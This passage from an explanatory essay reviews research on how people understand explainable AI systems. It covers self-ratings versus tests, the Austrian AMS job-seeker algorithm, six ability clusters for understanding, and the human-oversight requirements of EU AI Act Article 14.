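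It is less clear how many explainers stopped on purpose. The paper's summary says explainers "often" finished despite seeing remaining gaps, while its discussion says "a few" did. Many noticed the gaps only when they watched the video, so they hadn't decided to leave them. The researchers also asked only the explainers and never tested the listeners, so the gaps may have been larger or smaller than the explainers thought.

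Leaving the rest to practice makes sense for a board game, because a player who misunderstands a rule will soon find out. Eva couldn't learn about the AMS score this way, because if she misread it and missed out on a course, she might never realize that her misreading was the reason.

Schaffer and colleagues derive a possible rule from these explanations for when an AI system could stop explaining itself. It could stop when the user shows no further interest and has reached a satisfactory level of knowledge. The user decides whether the first condition is met, but someone else has to define a satisfactory level of knowledge.

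### Who should decide?

The best reason to trust the learner is that she knows what she wants the model for. If Eva only wants to know whether she will still get the regular range of support, learning that she is in the "medium" group is enough. A rule that made her study the weights first would waste her time. Christoph Baumberger's *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) supports this flexibility by arguing that context determines how much a person must grasp before we say that she understands. *Explanatory pragmatism*, a proposal for medical AI, likewise judges an explanation by whether it would help its audience gain the relevant kind of understanding.

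A recent dispute about scientists' understanding concerns the same issue. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and calls this belief an illusion. *Bounded Understanding Is Still Understanding* (Yu, Ariens and Vanhasbroeck, 2026) proposes calling partial understanding "bounded" instead, arguing that this helps scientists specify what question they are asking and whether their analysis answers it. Karl's second model was bounded in this sense. It was right about short registrations, but he went wrong by using it for a long one.

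But Karl didn't know where the boundary was, because a learner has to judge a model using the same beliefs that may be mistaken. *All illusions are wrong, but some are useful*, another paper in the dispute, defends illusions as a necessary part of theory but accepts that they become a problem once scientists grow complacent and stop trying to understand more. A rule that people should stop when they feel satisfied does not protect against this.

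An outside standard can catch mistakes that the learner can't see. This is especially important when those mistakes would harm someone else, as Karl would harm Ines by misjudging her score. However, whoever sets the standard has their own purposes. AMS might be content with counsellors who can defend a score to a client, while a group representing job-seekers would want counsellors who know when to overrule one. A statistician might insist on the probability curve, which neither AMS nor the job-seekers' group needs. Standards can also come from a person's role or from the law, but somebody still has to write them. A standard that is too demanding may also lead people to believe they can't understand the system, and some interview participants had already given up.

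These objections apply to different decisions, so one party doesn't have to make every decision. Eva can decide which questions she needs to answer, and someone else can check her answers. If she wants to know, for example, what would move her into the "high" group, her answer is right or wrong regardless of how she feels about it.

How much checking a person needs depends on who is harmed by a mistake and how soon it is discovered. A Quarto player can safely rely on his own judgment because he is the one who loses, and he will know within minutes. A counsellor's mistakes harm her clients, and she may not hear about them for months, if at all.

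## Can people tell how well they understand?

A counsellor who never hears about her mistakes has little to go on except her own sense of how well she understands the score. Many researchers also rely on people's own sense of their understanding, which they measure by asking people to rate it on a scale. This is self-reported understanding. Tested understanding is what people show on tasks with checkable answers. A rating takes seconds to collect and a good test takes far longer to write, so ratings would be a convenient substitute for tests if the two agreed.

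### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 Frank Keil and a fellow psychologist, Leonid Rozenblit, published a procedure that reveals the illusion of explanatory depth, the overconfidence people show about locks and bicycles until they have to explain them. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the steps:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
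2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People gave lower ratings after trying to explain than before. Other researchers later used two of the original studies to calculate the size of the drop as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the ratings (their standard deviation, *s*):

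$$d = \frac{\text{average before} - \text{average after}}{s} = 0.49$$

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.49 means about 69% of the later ratings lie below the average of the earlier ones. With no drop, the share would be 50%.

Rozenblit and Keil also compared different kinds of knowledge. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). If ratings dropped only because people become more modest after any hard task, the drop should have been as large for capitals as for zippers. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found that children show the illusion by second grade.

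Part of the drop may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A participant might likewise first rate how well they can use a zipper and then how well they can explain it, and both ratings could be accurate. The examples in the first step should reduce this confusion, but a counsellor who hears only "How well do you understand the score?" may well rate how easily she can read it off her screen.

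The drop in people's ratings of their own understanding after they try to explain something has replicated well. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reproduced it for political policies with a much larger sample than earlier studies. The stronger claim that trying to explain a policy also makes people's political views less extreme has not replicated consistently.

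Researchers know less about who is most prone to the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as WiFi. Counsellors at an employment agency, who are supposed to know how the score works, might likewise overestimate how well they can explain it. One possible reason for the graduates' result is that people confuse what they know with what they feel they ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor had found support for this in earlier work. But in their 2024 experiment, 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, and the social desirability of the knowledge had no direct effect.

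### The same illusion in explainable AI

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among people who use explanations of an AI system. They had two good reasons to expect it. First, people who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together, and a typical XAI explanation lists the parts with a number for each. Second, few people have any idea what a complete explanation of a machine-learning model would contain, whereas they know what it takes to name a capital correctly.

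Participants played a private lender on an imaginary lending platform. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees (here 100), predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment from seven characteristics. The screen showed 16 loan requests and coloured each characteristic by its Shapley value, which is its share of the difference between this prediction and the average one. The average risk was 32%, so for each borrower:

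$$\text{predicted risk} = 32\% + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_7$$

In one explanation, having three or more dependents lowered the borrower's risk by 7 percentage points. These contributions add up, like the weights in the AMS formula, but the AMS weights are the same for everyone. In a random forest, characteristics interact, so the same one can matter a lot for one borrower and very little for another. Someone who has understood the explanations for 16 borrowers may therefore still be wrong about the next one.

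Chromik and colleagues ran the study twice, with 40 people from a university mailing list whom a researcher supervised by video, and with 107 online workers who had no supervision. Participants rated their understanding after each stage, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Stage | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
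| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall into, and two asked which of three requests the model would rate as most or least risky. Supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants got 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86.

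Writing an explanation lowered the supervised group's ratings of their own understanding, as in the original studies, but had no significant effect on the online group's. Chromik and colleagues suspect that people have to put effort into an explanation before they notice what they don't know. Supervised participants spent 10.9 minutes writing, and online participants spent 6.7. But the groups also differed in how they were recruited and whether anyone was watching, so effort may not be the only reason for the different results.

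Taking the test didn't lower ratings significantly in either group. People can answer eight questions about a model without noticing that they are wrong about it. Ratings dropped when participants saw their answers beside the model's. Similarly, Karl found his mistake about earlier registrations only by predicting Eva's score and then checking it.

It is less certain that the first ratings were too high. The researchers had defined three points on the scale for participants. A 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the characteristics, and a 7 meant understanding the exact effect of each value and how the values interact. The average participant therefore claimed only a little more than a grasp of relative importance. Most of the test required people to place a prediction within 20 percentage points, which takes more than that, so someone could deserve a 4 and still do badly. The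 study also had no comparison like the one with capitals and film plots, so some of the drop in ratings may reflect disappointment at a low mark.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and these ratings are stronger evidence. On average, the online workers were more confident than the supervised group, although they had explored the explanations for less time (3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8) and their answers were further from the model's predictions.

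Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how the false confidence arises. When they met a surprising case, they made up a short rule to remember it. One rule, that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, left out other characteristics that mattered. Jonas's rule about apprenticeships and earlier AMS cases also leaves out relevant characteristics, and it would feel just as complete to him.

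People with little background in AI may be especially likely to misjudge how well they understand. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites a finding that AI novices gain less from explanations than experts do but are more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason.

### Learning about the AMS system alone or in a group

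In *Better Together?*, Schmude and colleagues collected ratings and test answers from 43 AI novices, people with little or no expertise in machine learning. Thirty-one took part in eight groups of three to five, and 12 took part alone. The participants were job-seekers, job counsellors or trainers, and people with no direct connection to the employment agency.

All participants first read a mock newspaper article about the AMS algorithm and gave a first rating of their understanding, from 1 to 5. They could then get explanations from 36 sheets of paper, each with a question and a short answer, with nine sheets each on the data, the details of the system, its use and its context. Participants started with four sheets and an overview of all 36 questions, and could ask for any of the others.

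After reading freely for a while, they worked on the case of Harald, a fictional job-seeker. They had to say whether he could change the data stored about him, whether the algorithm would put him in the "high", "medium" or "low" group, which support he would get, and whether he could appeal. They kept the sheets throughout, so the questions partly tested whether they could find information. Finally, they voted on whether the agency should use the system and rated their understanding again.

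People working alone did much better than people in groups. By the scores in the published table, individuals averaged 3.2 correct answers out of four (38 of 48 questions, or 79%), while group members averaged 2.2 (67 of 124, or 54%). Without one group of job trainers who had perfect scores, the average for group members falls to 1.8, barely above the 1.7 that people would get by guessing.

To answer the question about Harald's group, individuals often calculated his exact score, whereas none of the groups of participants did; they estimated it instead. In one of them, a participant reasoned that another job-seeker in the material had a score above 30%, so Harald must be above 25%. Individuals also tended to ask for at least as many sheets as whole groups did, and often read an entire category in one go.

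The comparison isn't entirely fair to the groups. Individuals had 20 minutes for the tasks and groups had 15, and 11 of the 12 individuals had a university degree. Education doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because Schmude and colleagues describe a university-educated group that also failed to calculate the score.

Groups explained and debated more. Members read sheets aloud, asked each other what they meant, and passed the arithmetic to whoever was best at it. In one group, a social counsellor who had favoured the system read the weights and turned against it, objecting that it rated men above women and counted care duties only for women. Three of the four members changed their votes from yes to no. In the only group that approved the system, three of four members switched from no to yes, partly to reach agreement. One said, "I say 'yes' but I'm leaning towards 'no'".

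Discussion didn't help everyone. The two groups made up mainly or entirely of job-seekers struggled with the sheets and tended to give up. Schmude and colleagues attribute this to both the difficult material and the lack of trust between people who didn't know one another.

They conclude that individual and group settings support different facets of understanding. Individuals were better at applying information, while groups did more explaining, interpreting, perspective-taking and empathising. The result for applying comes from a test, but the others are harder to compare because a person alone with a researcher has no other participants to explain things to. Several people in the individual setting said they missed hearing other views.

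### Ratings that stay the same while people learn

The ratings show none of this difference between individuals and groups. Of the 43 participants, 20 gave the same rating before and after the explanations, 12 gave a higher one and 11 gave a lower one. Schmude and colleagues write that most participants reported no change, although 20 of 43 is slightly less than half. The pattern was similar in both settings:

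| | Lower | Same | Higher | Average tasks correct (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In groups (31) | 8 | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Alone (12) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.2 |

Yet participants said in the interviews that they understood the system better. A job-seeker who rated their understanding a 4 both times called it "definitely better than before". A social counsellor who also gave two 4s said this "good understanding" was "much more informed now".

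Schmude and colleagues explain the contradiction by what they call calibrating understanding. Participants rated how much they understood of the information they knew to exist, and the explanations showed them that there was more of it than they had thought. Roughly:

$$\text{rating} \approx \frac{\text{what a person thinks she understands}}{\text{what she thinks there is to understand}}$$

Suppose that after reading the newspaper article, Eva thinks there are eight things to know about the system and she knows six of them. She would put her understanding at 75%. She then sees the overview of 36 questions and learns the answers to 18. Against this longer list, she would put her understanding at 50%, even though she knows three times as much as before.

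Two of the individuals fit this account well. They asked for more explanations than anyone else in the study, and both solved all four tasks. Neither raised their rating, and both became much less confident about their vote. One explained that they were "still missing so much information".

Schmude and colleagues cite another study with a similar pattern, in which people who received no explanation rated their understanding higher than people who received a faithful one. Recalibration would also explain why Chromik and colleagues' online participants gave an average rating of 4.33 before seeing any explanations but only 3.64 at the end. The explanations and corrected answers probably didn't leave them understanding less.

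Both the illusion of explanatory depth and recalibration can lower a person's rating of their own understanding. Under the illusion, the first rating was too high by the person's own standard, whereas recalibration changes the standard, so the two ratings can't be compared. Only a test given at the time of each rating could distinguish the two effects, and neither study included one. Schmude and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved understanding, but their participants did the tasks only once, at the end.

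Politeness may also explain some of what people said in the interviews. Group members gave their ratings anonymously, by dropping coloured slips into a container, but they told the researcher in person that they had learned something.

To detect recalibration, Schmude and colleagues suggest adding the question "How much information do you feel you currently have about the presented AI system?" This would help, but it measures how much people think they know, and recalibration changes how much they think there is to know. It might be better to ask how much they think there is still to learn. Researchers could also ask people at the end to rate again how well they understood the system at the beginning. If Eva now gives her earlier self a 2 instead of a 4, her standard has changed.

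In the *Better Together?* table, whether a person's rating rose or fell is almost unrelated to how well they did. People whose ratings rose solved an average of 2.6 of the four tasks, and people whose ratings fell solved 2.5. The level of the rating is slightly more informative. People who gave a 4 or 5 at the end solved 2.7 tasks on average, compared with 2.0 for everyone else. But grouping people by the ratings they gave after reading only the newspaper article produces the same two averages. There were few participants and many worked out their answers together, so these figures can't establish much, but they don't suggest that the explanations made people better judges of their own understanding.

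### When ratings and tests disagree

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), an early XAI study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, tested how well people understood a student admissions algorithm and asked them to rate their own understanding. Cheng and colleagues counted people as understanding the algorithm if they could tell which attributes caused its decisions and predict how a change in the situation would alter them. According to Schmude and colleagues, "white-box" explanations, which show the inner workings of a model, improved tested understanding but could overwhelm people and lower their ratings of their own understanding. Chromik and colleagues report that interactive explanations in the same study improved both.

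White-box explanations don't seem to always lower ratings and raise test scores, so researchers may not be able to correct for the effect. Clara Bove and colleagues later used similar explanations and found the opposite effect on understanding. The suggested reason is the change of subject from student admissions to finance. If that is right, researchers can't safely assume that the relation between ratings and test scores for one system holds for another.

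People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to which explanations help them understand. Schmude and colleagues cite a study in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones.

Chromik and colleagues observe that researchers nevertheless often evaluate explanations with a single rating and give participants little reason to reflect on it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, measured perceived understanding and perceived trust among participants who saw XAI charts with explanations written by a language model. The explanations helped people at every level of experience with XAI. But a fluent paragraph beside a chart could make people feel they understand the chart whether or not they do. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may count information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as something they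 already know.

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) narrowed 13,860 search results to 82 studies in which suitable people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. Of the 274 healthcare papers that reached the last round of selection, they excluded 84 because nobody had evaluated the system with users, and 39 because the evaluation didn't cover the explanation. They note that most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers define and measure these in many different ways. When two papers both report that doctors "understood" an explanation, one may have asked the doctors whether they understood it, while the other may have tested them.

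### What a self-rating is good for

A rating can still measure how an explanation feels to use, which matters because people stop reading when they feel lost. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) treats satisfaction and comprehension as separate goals, and a rating is a reasonable measure of satisfaction. If an explanation raises test scores but lowers ratings, as Cheng and colleagues' white-box explanations could, a designer might keep the content and make it less overwhelming.

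Even for this purpose, a single rating can mislead. The job-seeker who called their understanding "definitely better than before" solved one of the four tasks and said of them, "I'm too stupid for that". The two ratings of 4 alone would have suggested that this person was doing fine.

Ratings may also be useful in teaching. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of the supervised participants and 69% of the online ones agreed that explaining, predicting and then seeing the results had helped them judge their own understanding, although this is also a self-rating. A trainer at AMS could easily use the same sequence, and counsellors would discover their mistakes on practice cases instead of on clients.

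Ratings are most informative when people give them case by case. Suppose Karl and a colleague each predict the group for ten clients, and both get seven right. Karl is sure about all ten. His colleague is sure about seven but doubts her predictions for the three clients with long spells out of work, and those are the three she gets wrong. Their test scores would be the same, and if someone asked them how well they understood the system, Karl would probably give himself the higher rating.

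## Which abilities show that someone understands an AI system?

Counsellors like Karl and his colleague have to predict a client's group, but they may also have to spot a wrong score, tell a client why she got her score, or work out what would change it. Someone who can do one of these things can't always do the others.

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) suggests defining a person's understanding of a system by what they can do in relation to it. The paper sorts the relevant abilities into six clusters: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Someone who understands an aspect of a system typically has at least one of these abilities. Other things being equal, the better they are at it, the better they understand that aspect.

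### What the definition is for

Speith and colleagues don't claim to say what understanding ultimately is. They want a definition that works for XAI, and they set four criteria for it:

1. It should be plausible to researchers in all the disciplines involved. A lawyer who demands that people understand a system and a computer scientist who offers a method for achieving this need to mean the same thing.
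2. It should be versatile enough to cover the different kinds of understanding that different people need.
3. Researchers should be able to measure it by observing what people do.
4. It should make clear how understanding serves a desideratum, such as fairness or human oversight.

The third criterion requires understanding to show in behaviour, which nearly guarantees that abilities will be preferred to theories about what goes on inside a person's head. Speith and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion is pragmatic and that the other theories may capture something important about understanding in general. So even if abilities meet all four criteria, this only shows that they are a convenient way to define understanding in one field.

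Speith and colleagues argue that abilities meet the first criterion because several disciplines already rely on them. Their examples include work by the philosophers Alison Hills and Henk de Regt, a book on causes by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, an AI paper by Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues, and Mica Endsley's research on how people keep track of what is happening around them.

| Source | What someone who understands can do |
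|---|---|
| Hills | Follow an explanation, put it in her own words, infer the result from the reason and the reason from the result, and do the same in similar cases |
| De Regt | Predict a phenomenon, build models of it, and use them to control it |
| Pearl and Mackenzie | Notice what goes with what, work out what an action would change, and work out what would have happened otherwise |
| Thórisson and colleagues | Predict a phenomenon, achieve goals with it, explain it, and re-create it |
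| Endsley | Perceive what is in a situation, comprehend what it means, and project what will happen next |

The revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, which many teachers use, is also a list of things students can do. Most of these accounts include some form of prediction, and several rank the abilities from less to more demanding.

The lists do agree, but this may be because teachers and psychologists can't observe understanding directly, so they have to test what students can do, whatever they think understanding is. The lists also serve different purposes. Endsley's describes a person's awareness of her situation, while Thórisson and colleagues wanted a test that would work for machines as well as people. Speith and colleagues see these differences as a reason to draw up a separate list for XAI.

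### Six things a person might be able to do

Their running example is an AI system that ranks job applicants based on CVs and test results. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. One applicant is called April.

Recognising means knowing what a piece of information stands for. The manager sees a 10 beside April's name and knows that the system has ranked her tenth. That is enough to follow the system's recommendations without knowing anything else about it. Recognising is usually easy, but a layperson may be unable to read a saliency map or a table of correlations that has no labels.

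Assessing an AI system means accurately noticing when an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate or too likely to be inadequate. The manager may know what tenth place means but not whether April deserves it. Sometimes assessing takes only general knowledge. For example, anyone can see that a system has failed when it labels a photograph of a person as a gorilla. But people may need to know how the system reached its result to notice unfairness.

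Predicting means anticipating what the system will do. A careers consultant who has seen how the company ranks people expects April to rank well. The consultant may have learned this just by watching which applicants succeed, without knowing the causes. Assessing doesn't require this familiarity. A manager can see that ranking the most experienced nurse last for a nursing job is absurd, even if she would never have predicted it.

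Intervening means acting on the system to achieve a goal. April might do this by adding information to her application that she knows will count in her favour, and a developer might do it by changing how the system processes applications. People predict by reasoning from the input to the result, but to intervene they have to start from the result they want and look for changes that would produce it. Petra can predict Eva's AMS score in another district by adjusting one number. To get Eva into the "high" group, she has to find changes that would raise the score to the cutoff. Eva can't change her age or gender, and she will still have a child to look after, so Petra can tell her that moving to another district would not be enough.

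Explaining means saying what caused an output, or how the parts of a system work together. Suppose the hiring system is a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of questions. Someone who says that April's education counted against her has given a partial explanation. A complete one would describe every question in the tree, their order and how the answers lead to a rank. People who can intervene can't always explain. The consultant may know how to improve a CV for this system but be unable to say why the changes work. And someone who can explain the system may lack the technical skill to change it. Speith and colleagues therefore put intervening and explaining on the same level.

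Designing a system is the most demanding ability. It means specifying which components the system needs, how they fit together and how they produce results that meet certain requirements. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it, because the developer doesn't specify how the finished network works. By this standard, the developers of a large language model lack the highest form of understanding of it.

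Speith and colleagues also say that a complete explanation of a system is essentially a design for it. The AMS formula suggests that this is not quite right. Petra can list every weight and describe the curve, so a programmer could rebuild the formula from her explanation. But she may not know why its makers chose nine characteristics, or how much accuracy they would have lost by leaving out the district. Without that knowledge, she couldn't have designed a formula to meet a given standard of accuracy or fairness.

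### Why the pyramid is not a ladder

Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, because the higher abilities tend to be more demanding. But a person can have a higher ability without a lower one.

Suppose a data scientist traces April's application through the decision tree and finds that she ranked lower because she had no business degree. He can explain her rank completely, but he knows nothing about the job, so he doesn't know that nobody needs a business degree to do it. A manager with 20 years in the trade would see the problem at once if someone told her that the tree used the degree to rank applicants.

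Similarly, Petra can explain every point of Eva's 61%. But she can't work out from the weights whether an employment agency should deduct points from mothers and not from fathers, because that depends on the labour market, the law and fairness.

The difficulty of an ability also depends on what a person applies it to. Judging whether one decision relied on gender may be easier than judging whether a whole system is fair. So assessing a whole system can be harder than predicting a single output, even though assessing is lower on the pyramid.

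So researchers can't test one of the harder abilities and assume that participants have the rest, and the top of the pyramid is often the wrong goal. Speith and colleagues say that explanations should give people whichever abilities their purpose requires.

### How the four definitions compare

Schmude and colleagues' four definitions of understanding and the six clusters come from separate papers, so they match only loosely.

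| Definition of understanding | Closest abilities | No clear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting and applying information | Explaining, predicting, intervening | – |
| Grasping structure by simplifying | Predicting from a short rule, giving a partial explanation | Choosing what to leave out |
| Showing six facets | *Explain*: explaining. *Interpret*: recognising, assessing. *Apply*: predicting, intervening. *Take perspective*: assessing, in part | Empathising, self-reflecting |
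| Having a working mental model | Predicting, by running the model | Noticing a gap and deciding whether it matters |

The abilities fit the first definition best, since Grimm explains grasping as an ability to answer what-if questions. Designing doesn't appear in the table. None of the definitions requires people to be able to build what they understand, although Wiggins and McTighe list "design" among their verbs for explaining.

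Empathy has no clear counterpart among the clusters because they cover only abilities that concern the AI system. A hiring manager could have all six abilities and still be unable to imagine how April will take her rejection. Even if imagining her reaction counts as a kind of prediction, it is a prediction about April, and a manager could make it just as well if a colleague had rejected her.

Self-reflection is a more serious omission. Karl's colleague knew which clients she was likely to get wrong, but none of the clusters covers this ability because it concerns her own judgement rather than the system. Researchers could measure it alongside any of the six abilities by asking people how sure they are of each answer.

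### Who needs which ability

The approach is most useful for meeting the fourth criterion, a clear link between understanding and its purpose. A researcher can say who needs to be able to do what, instead of saying that people should understand a hiring system "for the sake of fairness".

Suppose the company rejects April. To find out whether the decision was unfair, she needs to be able to assess what led to it, especially whether a protected attribute such as her gender played a part. Sam, an outside auditor, checks whether the system as a whole meets a particular definition of fairness. He has to assess statistics about its behaviour and reliably predict whether it will keep meeting that definition. If it doesn't meet the definition, a developer has to be able to intervene.

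April and Sam want to know whether the system is fair, and finding out would be epistemic satisfaction of the desideratum, fairness. The developer's job is to make the system fair, which is substantial satisfaction.

Speith and colleagues also apply their clusters to what the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to navigate a system of rules to reach one's goals and to hold decision-makers to account. To navigate the rules, April needs to predict whether she will get an interview and, if she doesn't get one, work out what to change before the next round. To hold decision-makers to account, she needs to assess the decision, and the manager may need to be able to explain it to her and justify the criteria.

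| Person | Purpose | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Use the ranking | Recognise |
| April | Find out whether her rejection was unfair | Assess one decision |
| April | Get an interview next time | Predict, then intervene on her application |
| Hiring manager | Answer for the decision | Explain it to April |
| Sam, the auditor | Check that the system is fair and will stay fair | Assess the whole system and predict its behaviour |
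| Developer | Correct an unfair system | Intervene on how it processes applications |
| Developer | Replace a black box with a model people can follow | Design |

The table shows that no single person needs every ability, and that one person may depend on someone else's ability to achieve their own purpose. If the manager can't explain the decision, April may be unable to hold anyone to account, even if she understands her own part of the process well.

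But these abilities can be hard to acquire. Speith and colleagues suggest that April could use a method that shows which information led to her rejection. If it shows that gender had no influence and a gap in her career had a large one, April might conclude that the system treated her fairly. But if women in her field take more career breaks than men, the system could still disadvantage women, much as COMPAS could be unfair without using race. To assess the decision properly, April would also need information about career breaks that the explanation doesn't include.

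The AMS formula shows why people sometimes need to combine these abilities. Suppose an auditor finds that too few mothers reach the "high" group, and a developer responds by deleting the deduction for care obligations. Two more mothers among the 48 invented job-seekers described earlier would then count as "high". The developer would have successfully narrowed the gap, but both women would lose help, because AMS planned to give the "high" group less support. Someone also has to assess how the change would affect the women, which requires a different ability from editing the formula.

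### What EU law requires of human overseers

Speith and colleagues complain that lawmakers call for "sufficient understanding" of AI systems without considering that different situations require different kinds of understanding. They cite a draft of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns the people who oversee high-risk AI systems.

The 2021 proposal, quoted in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), required overseers to be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires them to be able to "properly understand" only the relevant ones. This is more realistic, since hardly anyone fully understands a large neural network, but "properly" gives a hiring manager little idea of what she has to learn.

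The rest of the provision is more helpful because it lists things that overseers must be able to do. The law doesn't use Speith and colleagues' clusters, but most of the items on its list are easy to match to them.

| Overseers must be able to | Closest ability |
|---|---|
| Properly understand relevant capacities and limitations, monitor the system, and detect and address faults | Assess and predict, and intervene to address a fault |
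| Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output | None |
| Interpret the output correctly | Recognise |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | Assess |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Intervene, in a very limited sense |

Monitoring involves predicting because a manager can notice "unexpected performance" only if she has some idea of what to expect. Assessing is probably the most important ability on the list, because almost anyone can press a stop button or reject a ranking, but knowing when to do so is hard. The AMS counsellors had full authority to overrule a score, which was enough for the court. Karl would have had the same authority, but he would have misjudged which scores to overrule.

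None of the clusters corresponds to Article 14's requirement to stay aware of over-reliance. The closest match is Wiggins and McTighe's self-reflection, since a manager has to notice her own habits. So a company could test its overseers on all six abilities and still miss part of what Article 14 covers.

The provision also doesn't require anyone to pass a test. The system has to reach the company in a form that enables overseers to do these things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies that use high-risk systems must also make sure that their overseers have the necessary competence. A signed training certificate would be weak evidence of this competence. It would be more convincing if the manager could pick out the faulty rankings from a set of past cases.

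None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days earlier. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

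The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency noted that the standard on human oversight was still under development (AESIA, 2025). Compliance would be much easier to check against a standard that named the abilities an overseer needs than against the word "properly".

### Are these abilities understanding, or only signs of it?

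The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects to defining interpretability by what people can do with a model, because she thinks such abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability. Speith and colleagues consider the same objection to their account of understanding. If Petra loses her voice, she can't explain Eva's score to Eva, but she still understands the score as well as she did the day before. So understanding must be something other than the ability to explain.

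They reply that a definition can be useful without capturing everything about a concept, and that in XAI the ability is often what people need. If a hiring manager understands a ranking but can't explain it, April still doesn't get her reasons.

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The mark of understanding*, argue that when we say someone understands something, we mean, and should always mean, that she has certain abilities. Which abilities these are depends on what she understands and on the context.

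They reach this view partly by rejecting the alternatives. They rule out a feeling of understanding because people can have the feeling and be mistaken, or understand without it. They also rule out a mental state because we can't observe it directly and, they argue, we don't value it directly. The argument about value is somewhat persuasive. If a counsellor had exactly the right picture of the formula in her head but could never use it to answer a question or spot a bad score, it's hard to say what the picture would be worth.

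Delarivière and Van Kerkhove also want an account of understanding that could apply to machines. When mathematicians used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, some objected that the computer's part in the proof gave nobody any understanding. Critics often say that computers lack understanding, but rarely say what is missing. If understanding consists of abilities, critics can name the abilities a computer lacks, and others can check whether it lacks them.

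The view has a weakness for teaching. Karl misjudges Eva, Ines and many other clients because of one false belief about earlier registrations. A list of his wrong answers would show that he lacks an ability, but his trainer needs to find the belief to correct it. So even if abilities are the best measure of understanding, researchers can still use mental models to find out why someone doesn't understand.

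### Tricks, luck and interested parties

Another objection is that people can seem to have an ability without understanding anything. A hiring manager could read April an explanation from the screen without understanding it. Someone could also predict well by luck if the system has only a few possible outputs. For example, a person who says that nobody is "high" will be right about most of the 48 invented job-seekers.

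Speith and colleagues reply that these people don't have the abilities in question, because reciting or guessing an answer doesn't count as explaining or predicting. They recommend asking people to rephrase an explanation or to predict what would happen in a range of what-if cases, and they reject self-ratings as a measure.

This reply could easily become circular. If reciting doesn't count as explaining *because* the person doesn't understand, then understanding is defined by an ability that is itself defined by understanding. To avoid this, researchers have to describe each ability by the range of cases it covers. In the experiment with ranked Twitter/X posts, for example, one participant did well by picking the shorter post. A tester can detect this shortcut by including long, popular posts, without deciding what understanding is. However, no finite test can rule out every shortcut, and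 Speith and colleagues accept that someone with a more demanding view of understanding will see test results as fallible evidence.

The risk is greater when whoever provides the explanation has something to gain. Speith and colleagues cite work by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues on "adversarial contexts", where the parties' interests conflict. A company that has rejected April would probably prefer an explanation that satisfies her to one that helps her challenge the decision. She might come away wrongly confident that she can judge the decision. It would be unwise to let such a company design the test of whether its explanations work.

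Krishnan also questions whether researchers need a concept of understanding at all. If the goal is a fair hiring system, they could work on fairness directly. Speith and colleagues give two reasons to study understanding anyway. First, many goals require the same abilities, so researchers can study those abilities once and use the results for several purposes. Second, how people reach a goal sometimes matters. An explanation could make April trust the system more just because the explanation sounds competent. Researchers who measured only trust would count this as a success, but a test of her ability to assess the system would show that her trust had no basis.

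### Knowledge, know-how or skill?

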